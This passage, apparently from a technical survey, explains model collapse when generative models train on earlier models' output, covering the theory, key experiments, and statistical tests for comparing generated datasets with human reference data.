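Each fit also moves the mean by a small random amount. After 100 generations, the expected squared displacement is 63% of the original variance, exactly equal to the variance the curve has lost. The final curve is therefore too narrow, and its centre is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from the original mean.

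Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias in the variance estimate, but the curve still collapses. Each refit now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and a long product of such factors tends towards zero, just as a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. After 100 generations the expected variance is unchanged because a few chains with very wide curves keep the average high, but the median chain has only about 36% of the original variance. With maximum likelihood, which divides by $n$, the median is about 13%. Shumailov and colleagues proved more generally that, with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability one while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that removing bias from the estimator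 slows the collapse.

Datasets of text have types as well as measurements. Take a type with a probability of 0.001, such as a story set in a particular country. A sample of 1,000 stories has no example of it with probability

$$0.999^{1000} = 0.37.$$

Suppose a type of example makes up 0.001 of the original data, and each model in a chain trains on a sample of 1,000 examples from the previous generation. If a sample contains no examples of the type, a model that reproduces the sample's proportions gives the type a probability of zero. The type then never returns if each generation's data replaces the last. Another sample may contain two or three examples of the type, and the next generation starts from that higher share. After ten generations, about 84% of chains have lost the type. In the others, its share averages about six times its original share, so the average over all chains is still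 0.001.

If the process ran long enough, every story would be of one type. Shumailov and colleagues show that each type's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. With 1,000 items per generation, reaching a single type takes on the order of 1,000 generations, and no developer trains that many models in a row. The early losses matter far more in practice, and common measures of diversity can miss them. In the example below, every generation has 1,000 items. One type makes up half of the original data, and 500 rare types make up 0.1% each.

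| Generations of replacement | Expected number of types left | Chance that two random items differ in type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 501 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 317 | 0.749 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.742 |

The last column is one minus the collision probability, and its expected value is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each generation. An auditor who tracked this measure would report a 1% loss of diversity after ten generations, even though five-sixths of the types had disappeared.

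### Sampling, model error and selection

Both examples above depend only on sampling error, which larger datasets reduce. In a dataset of a million items, a type with a probability of one in a thousand is almost certain to appear, but one with a probability of one in a million is still absent 37% of the time. Language has so many rare words, facts and subjects that a sample of any size may miss some of them.

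Model error remains even with unlimited data. Shumailov and colleagues divide it into the limits of what a model can represent and the limits of the training procedure. For example, no single bell curve can match data with two separate humps. The first fit creates this error, and if nothing else went wrong, later fits would only reproduce it. A neural network can also give some probability to things that never occur, or no probability to things that do. The next network then learns these mistakes from the first one's samples.

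Selection is any step that makes some outputs more likely to enter the dataset than they would be under the model's own probabilities. It includes filters, people's choices about what to publish, and sampling settings such as temperature. A temperature $\tau$ below one favours likely outputs because it raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results. For a bell curve, this multiplies the variance by $\tau$, so ten generations at a temperature of 0.9 leave 35% of the variance, however large the samples. Sampling error alone, with 100 numbers per generation, would leave 90%. Language models apply temperature one token at a time, so these figures don't carry over to them exactly.

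A developer has to know which cause of drift dominates to choose a remedy. For example, generating ten times as much data reduces sampling error but does not stop a filter from rejecting dialect.

### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested recursive training on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then prompted the fine-tuned model with each 64-token block of the original training text and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained another model on that dataset, used it to generate a new dataset, and repeated the process. They ran each experiment five times.

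When none of the original text was kept, performance on real text fell by what the paper describes as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, but an increase of 20 to 28 points fits better with the starting value of 34. When a random 10% of the original data was mixed in at every generation, the degradation was minor. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 10%, because those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

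Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also a growing number of passages that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Perpendicular architecture, while the generation-nine model listed jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. To test whether repetition caused these changes, the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves. Perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

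This experiment can't separate the causes of collapse. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random, so selection affected each generation of data along with sampling error and model error. The prompts were always real text, which probably kept the models closer to the original subject matter than free generation would have.

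The other founding study, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), used image generators. It compared three kinds of training loop, which *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated images. The synthetic augmentation loop adds the original real images to the training data, and the fresh data loop adds new real ones. Every generation trained from scratch, and only the fresh data loop avoided degradation.

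Alemohammad and colleagues measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, and diversity by recall, the share of the real variety that the generator covers. They concluded that quality or diversity will progressively decline unless each generation of models trains on enough fresh real data, and they saw appreciable decline within a few generations. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), after mad cow disease.

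Quality and diversity do not necessarily decline together. Rice Magazine's *AI's Mad Loops* explains that when users keep only the best-looking outputs, quality lasts for more generations but diversity falls even faster. Someone who judged the images one at a time would see good images throughout.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Few developers discard their old data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement, where each model trains only on the previous model's output, with accumulation, where it trains on the original data and the output of all earlier models.

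The language experiment used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each model was trained from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories, and then generated a new dataset of equal size. When each new generation trained only on the previous generation's output, the loss on held-out stories rose at every model size and at both sampling temperatures, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. By the eighth generation, one model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the generated stories were instead added to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell.

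Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers repeated the replacement experiment with generated datasets that grew to match the accumulated ones in size. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories helped beyond the effect of extra data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the results show how well each regime preserves its starting data, which was not human writing.

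#### Why one error grows and the other stops

Even the simple case of estimating a mean shows the difference. Each generation draws a batch of $T$ numbers from a distribution centered on the current estimate, with fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The batch average differs from the current estimate by a random error with variance $s = \sigma^2/T$. Under replacement, each batch average becomes the next estimate, so the independent errors add up and the expected squared error after $n$ fits is $ns$.

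Under accumulation, the new batch is only one of $n$ batches in the pool. If $m_{n-1}$ is the old estimate and $e_n$ the new batch's error, the pooled average becomes

$$m_n = \frac{(n-1)\,m_{n-1} + (m_{n-1}+e_n)}{n} = m_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

The $n$th error thus enters at $1/n$ of its size, and its variance at $1/n^2$. The total is

$$E[(m_n-\mu)^2] = s\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,s \approx 1.64\,s.$$

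Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that accumulation also bounds the error in linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship and then supplies noisy labels for the next. The same sum appears in the error. If the dataset is instead purely generated and grows each round, the terms are $1/i$ and the sum grows like the logarithm of $n$. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the error of the first fit to real data.

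| Number of fits | Replace, constant size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate | All real data, growing size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The last column shows that after 100 fits, the accumulated pool gives a less accurate estimate than the original dataset alone, even though it is 100 times as large. The generated batches carry no new information about the real mean, so at best they make the estimate only slightly worse.

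The bound depends on several assumptions: that the model has the right form, that batches are the same size, that there is enough data to determine every parameter, and that errors in different generations are independent and average zero. Selection breaks the last of these. If a filter shifts every generated batch by an amount $b$ in the same direction, the accumulated estimate shifts by

$$b\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

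After 100 fits the drift is $4.2b$, compared with $99b$ under replacement. It grows slowly but without limit, so a developer who accumulates data and always filters for cheerful stories should still expect the stories to become more cheerful.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models eventually generated the same face over and over. Accumulation slowed the decline, but the test error kept rising. The later models still varied faces by major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. For models of molecular shapes, the error stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention that Gonzalo Martínez and others saw fast deterioration despite accumulation, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset,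 but they do not explain the discrepancy.

### Which of these is a collapse?

Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends on how collapse is defined. In the chain described earlier, which starts with one real batch and adds generated batches to it, the error levels off at 1.64 times the error of the first fit.

| Test for collapse | Source | Verdict on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the error grow without limit? | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | No collapse |
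| Does the estimate fail to approach the truth? | Turgeman and Tirer | Collapse |
| Is the error much larger than with as much natural data? | Wu, Zhou and Su | Collapse |
| Does the error level off no lower than the first model's? | *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* | Degradation "mitigated" but not prevented |
| Has the model begun to lose the tail? | Shumailov and colleagues | The error of the mean cannot tell |

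All five can be right about the same chain. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, ask whether recursive estimates eventually become exact. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, compare a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. They also cite a 2025 discussion by Schaeffer and others of how definitions of collapse vary. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes slowing the degradation from preventing it.

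A model can also pass the first test in the table while failing the last. The face generators nearly did this. Their error rose slowly, but they stopped generating faces with glasses. For someone training a medical assistant on a dataset, losing the rare diseases is serious even if the average error is bounded, so the test based on the tail is the most useful here.

The same difference between definitions helps explain results that seem to contradict the bound for accumulation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that larger models tend to amplify it. A small share can do harm without making the error grow. Suppose 1% of a dataset comes from a model whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. The dataset's mean is then off by 0.01 standard deviations, however large the dataset becomes.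 Random error falls below that level at about 10,000 items, after which adding more of the same mixture barely reduces the total error but doesn't increase it.

Xie and Hu also describe collapse as generally irreversible. That is true if the developer has discarded the original data, because the last model in the chain no longer contains the missing types. A developer who kept the data can train a new model on it.

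Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir also proved a positive result, for repeated maximum likelihood estimation with accumulating data. According to Turgeman and Tirer, Barzilai and Shamir's guarantee covers only a limited number of generations for any given sample size. This limit may matter less in practice because real chains are short.

### Curation across generations

Most developers select what they train on, and selection compounds. If $w(x)$ is the relative chance that an item $x$ passes the filter, and each model reproduces the filtered data perfectly, then after $t$ generations of replacement

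$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,w(x)^t.$$

Writing the filter as $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$ turns this into the formula for the best policy in preference training, with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten generations of a mild filter therefore have the same effect as one round of reward training with a tenth of the penalty. The expected score $r$ rises with every generation, and the output concentrates on whatever scores highest. If the score measures what people want, the average item improves, but the output loses everything that scores slightly lower, including items some people would have preferred.

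Fresh data limits how far curation can push a dataset. Let a share $\alpha$ of each new batch be generated and let the filter shift the generated part by $b$. The shift then settles where the filter's push equals the pull of the real data:

$$m = \alpha(m+b), \qquad m = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,b.$$

With equal parts of real and generated data the final shift is $b$, and with 90% generated data it is $9b$. Adding real data keeps the drift finite, but to remove it the developer has to change the filter.

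#### When a verifier helps

A verifier is a check that separates good outputs from bad ones, such as a program that runs generated code. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* cites verifiers and fresh real data as two kinds of outside information that have prevented degradation in earlier work. Its own method, SIMS, is meant to prevent degradation without any outside information.

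A good verifier can easily remove errors faster than a model adds them. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers to maths problems are right, and that the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted answers are then right. The next model learns from a dataset that is more accurate than its teacher's unfiltered answers, because the verifier supplied information that the teacher lacked.

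However, a verifier checks answers for correctness one at a time, so it doesn't measure their variety, and it may also treat unusual answers differently. Suppose it passes 95% of correct solutions that use routine methods but only 80% of those that use unusual ones. By the same arithmetic that spreads a tic, the unusual solutions would fall from 10% to 2% of correct answers in ten generations, while nearly all the answers stayed right.

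Correcting bad outputs instead of rejecting them might avoid part of the loss, since unusual items that need repair stay in the dataset. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* studied correction for images and human motion. But stories and opinions have no equivalent of a test suite, so a model's scores for them reflect a preference, and those scores act as the filter $w$ in the formula above.

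### How much fresh data is enough?

In early work on training loops with a fixed set of real data, Quentin Bertrand and others proved that such loops need not collapse if the share of generated data is low enough. Turgeman and Tirer point out that the proof also requires the first model to be close enough to the data.

Turgeman and Tirer studied a situation closer to collecting text from the web. Data accumulates, each new batch mixes real and generated items, and the model treats them all alike because it can't tell which are which. They assumed that the real data follows a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Let $\alpha_t$ be the generated share of the batch added in round $t$, $n_t$ the size of that batch and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool afterwards. The fitted curve approaches the true one exactly when

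$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty.$$

Each term is the fresh real data's share of the pool. Only the generated part of the new batch repeats an existing error, so each round shrinks the expected error by exactly that share. The sum of the terms matters because a long product of factors slightly below one approaches zero only if the reductions add up to infinity.

Any constant share of real data satisfies this condition, even one item in a thousand. The share may also decline towards zero, if slowly enough. With equal batches, a real share of $1/\ln(t+2)$ is enough, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ is not. With no fresh data, the mean's squared error never reaches zero, but it never exceeds twice its starting value.

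With equal batches and a constant generated share $\alpha$, the surviving part of the initial error shrinks like $N^{-(1-\alpha)}$, so its square shrinks like $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. The squared random error from sampling shrinks like $1/N$. The overall squared error shrinks at the slower of these two rates, which are equal when half of each batch is generated. Above that share, recovery slows as $\alpha$ grows.

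| Generated share of each new batch | Squared error shrinks like | Growth in the pool needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | $1/N$ | 2 times |
| 75% | $N^{-0.5}$ | 4 times |
| 90% | $N^{-0.2}$ | 32 times |
| 99% | $N^{-0.02}$ | about $10^{15}$ times |

A guarantee that requires $10^{15}$ times more data has no practical use. The error can also rise before it falls. In one setting, with 20 initial samples and ten more per round, the squared error first rose by 25% when 90% of each batch was generated, and by 62% when 99% was. A developer who stopped after a few generations might see only decline, even though the theory guarantees eventual recovery.

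Turgeman and Tirer tested the same mixtures on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on small photographs. For every mixture with some fresh real data, the standard image quality score was better than its initial value at every iteration. Without any fresh real data, the score never improved but stayed bounded. When the generated share was large, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be the cause.

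*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) gives a geometric analysis implying that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work suggested, and it cites evidence that a small fixed proportion is not enough. Different regimes may explain part of the disagreement. If a developer replaces the data every round with 10% fresh human data and 90% output from the latest model, the mean's squared error levels off at $1/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 5.3, times the error of the first fit. At 1% fresh data, it levels off at about 50 times. Without the accumulated pool, then, a small constant share of human data keeps the error from growing indefinitely, but the error may still be much too high.

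Fresh data also lets lost types return. If each generation's dataset of 1,000 items includes 100 new human-written ones, a lost type with a probability of 0.001 has about a 10% chance of reappearing in any given generation, so it may still be missing for ten generations at a time.

#### Several models

Models also learn from one another, which a chain describes poorly. Wu, Zhou and Su represent the models as points in a network, with an arrow from one to another if the second trains on the first's output. Each model trains on new data every round. Natural data sources and models that no longer change are stable points. Wu, Zhou and Su prove for linear regression, and in the limit of large samples for a wider class of methods, that collapse depends on whether a model receives information from others that have no path back to a stable point.

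A model's error can keep growing even when one of its sources is reliable. For example, a student model might learn half from human text and half from a second model that trains only on its own output. The second model's error grows every round, and half of it reaches the student. If the second model also trained on some human text each round, the error in both models would stay bounded.

By this criterion, ordinary distillation from a finished teacher doesn't cause collapse, even if every example is generated, because the teacher doesn't change between rounds. This fits with developers' success in training on generated data. The data can still be inaccurate, however, and the student inherits the teacher's errors and lacks whatever the teacher had already lost.

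### What anyone has shown in language models

The most precise results concern normal distributions and linear regression, where researchers can calculate the error exactly. The language experiments use small models, from 9 million parameters (the smallest that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained) to half a billion (Proskurina and colleagues), and mostly replace all or nearly all of the data with model output. None of them trains models the way developers build large commercial ones, with new human text, several teacher models, filters and verifiers. The experiments show that replacing the data damages small language models, but they provide little evidence about how fast a large model trained on mixed data would change.

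The first losses in language models also differ from a shrinking variance. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes work in which the tail of a power law, which holds the increasingly rare items, is cut off instead of thinning evenly. It also cites language models whose text still reads well when it is no longer true, so a reviewer who reads for style would approve it.

Average loss is nearly as insensitive to the decline of rare types. If a model's probability for a type falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 and the other types share the difference, the expected loss rises by about 0.0014 nats per item (nats measure loss in natural logarithms). At two nats a token, a 100-token answer has a loss of 200 nats, so nobody would notice the increase, although users would see that type a tenth as often. Proskurina and colleagues' model showed the same pattern. Its perplexity on its own training data improved while the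 gender gaps widened.

### Forecasting the loss of a rare type

Running many generations to see what disappears takes a lot of compute. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to forecast the loss from much less training in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. In their basic setting, each generation trains on 128 examples, some fresh real data and the rest output from the previous model. The rare type might make up 5% of the real data. They estimate the probability that, after six generations, the most typical examples of the rare type, which they call its core, have less than half of their original share.

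The forecast combines an exact calculation with a measurement. If the researchers know a model's output probabilities, they can calculate exactly how likely each number of rare examples is in the next randomly sampled training set. Nobody can calculate how a neural network responds to a training set with, say, four rare examples instead of six, so the researchers measured this by training many single models on datasets with different counts and recording how often each produced the rare type. They could then work out the probability of every count after one round and use the result to calculate the next, up to the sixth.

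They fixed their forecasts in advance and compared them with independent chains of models. The forecast probability of losing the core was wrong by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of ten kinds of generator trained on points in a plane. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of the image-generation method DDIM. That generator accumulated strange outputs from round to round, so it responded differently to the same counts over time. Changing the sampling procedure reduced the error to 4.9 points.

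The method needs slightly more training than "single-generation" suggests, because the researchers also ran short pilot chains and saved outputs from as late as the fifth round to build realistic training sets for the measurements. Even so, in their main image comparison, it reached an average error of about 4 points with 5,694 training runs, while interpolating between full chains gave an error of 6.4 points after 18,816 runs.

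The most useful finding for an auditor is that a class can keep its share of the output while its most typical examples become rarer. In an experiment on pictures of clothes, T-shirts were the common type and bags made up 20% of the data. Each round, the researchers slightly distorted the generated images before training the next model on them. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. But the most typical bags, those the classifier scored at or above the median for real ones, had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the distortion.

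The distortion had two opposing effects, which explain the difference. It pushed some T-shirts over the boundary into the bag category, and it spread the clear examples of bags out towards the edges. A count of labels shows only the total. Something similar could happen in text if a dataset kept its share of "stories set in Nigeria" while the stories lost everything specific to Nigeria, but Zhang and colleagues did not test language models.

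Their method also requires someone to name the rare type in advance and define its core. It gives the probability that this type will disappear, but doesn't identify which types are most at risk. A developer could make a rough list of those from the counts alone, because any type with fewer than about three examples in the training set has a substantial chance of having none in the next set of the same size. That chance is about 37% for a type with one example, 14% for a type with two, and 5% for a type with three.

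## Testing a generated dataset against a reference

Suppose half the stories in a dataset are meant to have a female lead, and an auditor finds that 55% of a random sample do. If the sample has only 20 stories, this means little, because a dataset that met the target exactly would still produce at least 11 female leads about 41% of the time. The same percentage in a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly mean that the dataset misses its target.

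An auditor can calculate in advance how large a sample to draw. The calculation needs a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when the dataset matches its target (usually 5%), and a power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference (usually 80%). For a target rate $p_0$ and a true rate $p_1$, the required number of examples is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

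where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 780 examples. Telling 52.5% from 50% takes about 3,100, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. If the reference is itself a sample, its rate is uncertain too, and telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 examples from each dataset. Rare features need even more. Telling a rate of 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 10,000 examples, although one rate is double the other.

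The formula assumes independent examples, but answers to the same prompt are not independent. If $m$ answers share each prompt and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the sample has to be $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the required sample rises from 780 examples to about 4,300.

Sample size matters when a person or a model has to read each example, but a program can count a word in the whole file without sampling error.

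### What a sample has not shown

Finding no example of something in a sample only limits how common it can be. If a feature has rate $p$, a random sample of $n$ examples misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An auditor who reads 300 random medical questions and finds no patient over sixty can be 95% confident that such patients appear in less than 1% of the dataset. A dataset of 100,000 questions could still contain up to 1,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the auditor would have to read 30,000 questions and still find none. If a model does the reading and recognises only half of the older patients, the limit doubles to $6/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions read.

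This limit applies to a feature that the auditor has named. Good–Turing estimation, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the combined share of all the types that a sample missed, whatever they are. If $N_1$ types appear exactly once in a sample of $n$, the estimate is

$$U \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To see why, let type $i$ have share $p_i$. The sample misses it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected combined share of the missed types is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of types that appear exactly once is $\sum_i n p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and dividing this by $n$ gives almost the same sum.

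If 150 plots appear exactly once among 1,000 sampled stories, the next story has about a 15% chance of having a plot that the auditor has not seen. This estimate gives only the combined share of the unseen plots, so there could be twenty of them or ten thousand. To find plots that people write but the teacher model never does, the auditor must still compare the dataset with human stories.

### Comparing whole distributions

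Someone has to choose a feature before measuring its rate. A two-sample test instead checks whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the general procedure, which is to assume, as the null hypothesis, that the two distributions are equal, compute a statistic from the samples, and reject the hypothesis if a value that large would rarely occur by chance.

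#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of items within each dataset with the similarity of items across the two. With $X$ and $X'$ drawn from the generated data, $Y$ and $Y'$ from the reference, and $k$ a measure of similarity, *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2E[k(X,Y)].$$

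Take the ten metaphors for time again, of which 60% used a river, 20% an ocean and 20% a thief. Suppose that people write 20% rivers, 20% oceans and 60% thieves. As before, rivers and oceans have a similarity of 0.8, and thieves have a similarity of 0 to either. Two generated metaphors then have an average similarity of 0.632, two human ones 0.504, and one of each 0.408, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.632 + 0.504 - 2 \times 0.408 = 0.32.$$

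For real text, the similarity is usually a function of the distance between two texts' embeddings $x$ and $y$, such as $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2}$. The width $h$ sets how close two texts must be to count as similar, and is often set to the median distance between all pairs. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual estimate from samples, which leaves out each item's similarity to itself.

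An auditor can estimate how large an MMD chance alone would produce by pooling the two samples, randomly splitting them into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputing the MMD. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the values from 999 such shuffles, it is significant at the 5% level. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that existing kernel tests differ mainly in their test statistic and in how they set the significance threshold.

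The MMD also helps locate where the datasets differ. For each item, the auditor subtracts its average similarity to the reference from its average similarity to the generated data. In the example, the resulting scores are 0.40 for rivers, 0.32 for oceans and −0.40 for thieves. Oceans are equally common in both datasets and score highly only because they resemble rivers, so a high score identifies a region of the data worth reading but doesn't prove that the item itself is too common.

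#### MAUVE

The score introduced in *MAUVE* (2021) was designed for comparing model-written text with human text. It embeds the texts, sorts them all into clusters, and records each cluster's share of the generated texts, $Q$, and of the human texts, $P$. It then measures how far each is from mixtures of the two, $R = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. Using mixtures avoids the infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence that results when one dataset has no text in some cluster. Each value of $\lambda$ gives a point

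$$\bigl(e^{-c\,KL(Q\|R)},\; e^{-c\,KL(P\|R)}\bigr),$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 when the cluster shares are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The first coordinate drops when the model writes things that people rarely do, and the second when people write things that the model rarely does.

#### Precision and recall

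A single distance can't show whether a dataset contains implausible items or lacks realistic ones. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) cites a case in which two image generators had similar scores on a standard distance measure but differed in both respects. Precision and recall measure the two problems separately.

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) draws a sphere around the embedding of each real item, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated items that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real items that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated items.

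A single generated outlier can inflate recall, as *Rarity Score* (2022) points out. For example, suppose the embeddings have one dimension, and nine generated items lie between 0 and 1 while a tenth lies at 10. With $k=1$, the tenth item's sphere has a radius of at least 9, so every real item between 1 and 19 counts as covered. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* proposes an alternative to recall, called coverage, which draws the spheres around the real items instead and counts how many contain a generated item.

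#### Classifier tests

In a classifier two-sample test, the auditor labels every item "generated" or "reference", trains a classifier on part of the pooled data, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are identical and the datasets are equal in size, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 held-out items, accuracy would then exceed about 52.6% only 5% of the time.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two weaknesses of testing with a classifier's accuracy. The items used to train the classifier can't count towards the test statistic, which makes the method unsuitable for small datasets, and accuracy discards information because it records only whether each prediction is right. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. If the datasets are the same size and the classifier is well trained,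 its odds that an item is generated estimate how many times more likely that item is under the generated distribution than under the reference. An auditor can combine the evidence from many independent items by multiplying these ratios.

The best accuracy any classifier can reach is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two datasets' shares of type $i$.

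The next table compares the teacher's metaphors (60% river, 20% ocean, 20% thief) with three invented human references. Each kind of metaphor is a separate cluster, recall is counted by kind, and the point shown from the MAUVE curve is the one where $\lambda = 0.5$. The weaver metaphor has no similarity to the other three kinds.

| What people write | MMD² | MAUVE midpoint | Recall | Best accuracy |
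|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% river, 20% ocean, 60% thief | 0.32 | (0.59, 0.59) | 1 | 70% |
| 20% river, 60% ocean, 20% thief | 0.064 | (0.59, 0.59) | 1 | 70% |
| 48% river, 16% ocean, 16% thief, 20% weaver | 0.065 | (0.59, 0.80) | 0.8 | 60% |

Only the MMD treats swapping rivers for oceans as a smaller change than swapping rivers for thieves. Only recall directly measures what share of human metaphors are of a kind the teacher never writes. But recall ignores proportions, so it stays at 1 in the first two rows, and a dataset with 99% rivers could still pass.

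### What the embedding hides

The MMD, MAUVE, and precision and recall all depend on the embedding. If the embedding gives river and ocean metaphors the same numbers, no later calculation can separate them. In the second row of the table, the MMD would be zero and the MAUVE score would be 1. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that for suitable kernels the MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. When an auditor applies the MMD to embeddings, this guarantee covers the distributions of the embeddings, not those of the texts.

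An embedding built to capture topic may discard spelling, layout and repeated names. Training the encoder for the comparison helps, but the choice of encoder still matters. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which of four base models had written a text. A classifier built on BERT, an encoder from 2018, was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for one built on the newer LLM2vec. Both were given the same texts, so BERT's lower accuracy partly reflects differences it could not detect.

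Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, criticise existing comparisons for relying on similarity between embeddings and overlooking what examples do during training. They train a model on each dataset and record the probability it gives each example's correct label, how much that probability varies during training, and how often its prediction is right. They then compare the distributions of these values for generated and human data. This method is closer to what a developer cares about than embedding similarity is, but it needs labelled tasks such as sentiment classification, and the results could depend on which model is trained.

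### Telling one web dataset from another

The classifier test has found differences that people can barely see. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared pre-training datasets. Two of them, C4 and FineWeb, come from the same public web archive, and their makers filtered and deduplicated the text in similar ways. A classifier with 160 million parameters identified the source of a single text 88% of the time. Two machine learning researchers averaged 63% on 50 texts from each dataset after studying some labelled examples. They had much less practice than the classifier, which trained on 160 million tokens from each dataset, so 63% isn't the limit of human ability.

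Mansour and Heckel then removed possible clues to see which ones the classifier had used. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the texts in three ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten freely, with little formatting | 66.0% |
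| Original wording, with formatting removed by a program | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting accounts for much of the difference, though accuracy stayed above chance without it. The 63.5% accuracy for word counts came from a much simpler classifier, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the signal is in the vocabulary. Mansour and Heckel conclude that format, vocabulary and content all contribute.

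These differences carry over to models trained on the data. Mansour and Heckel generated texts from three public models, each pre-trained on a different web dataset and prompted with a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% of the original texts. Classifying the output of a model trained on several known sources also gave a rough estimate of each source's share of the training data, although the classifier confused two sources that overlapped.

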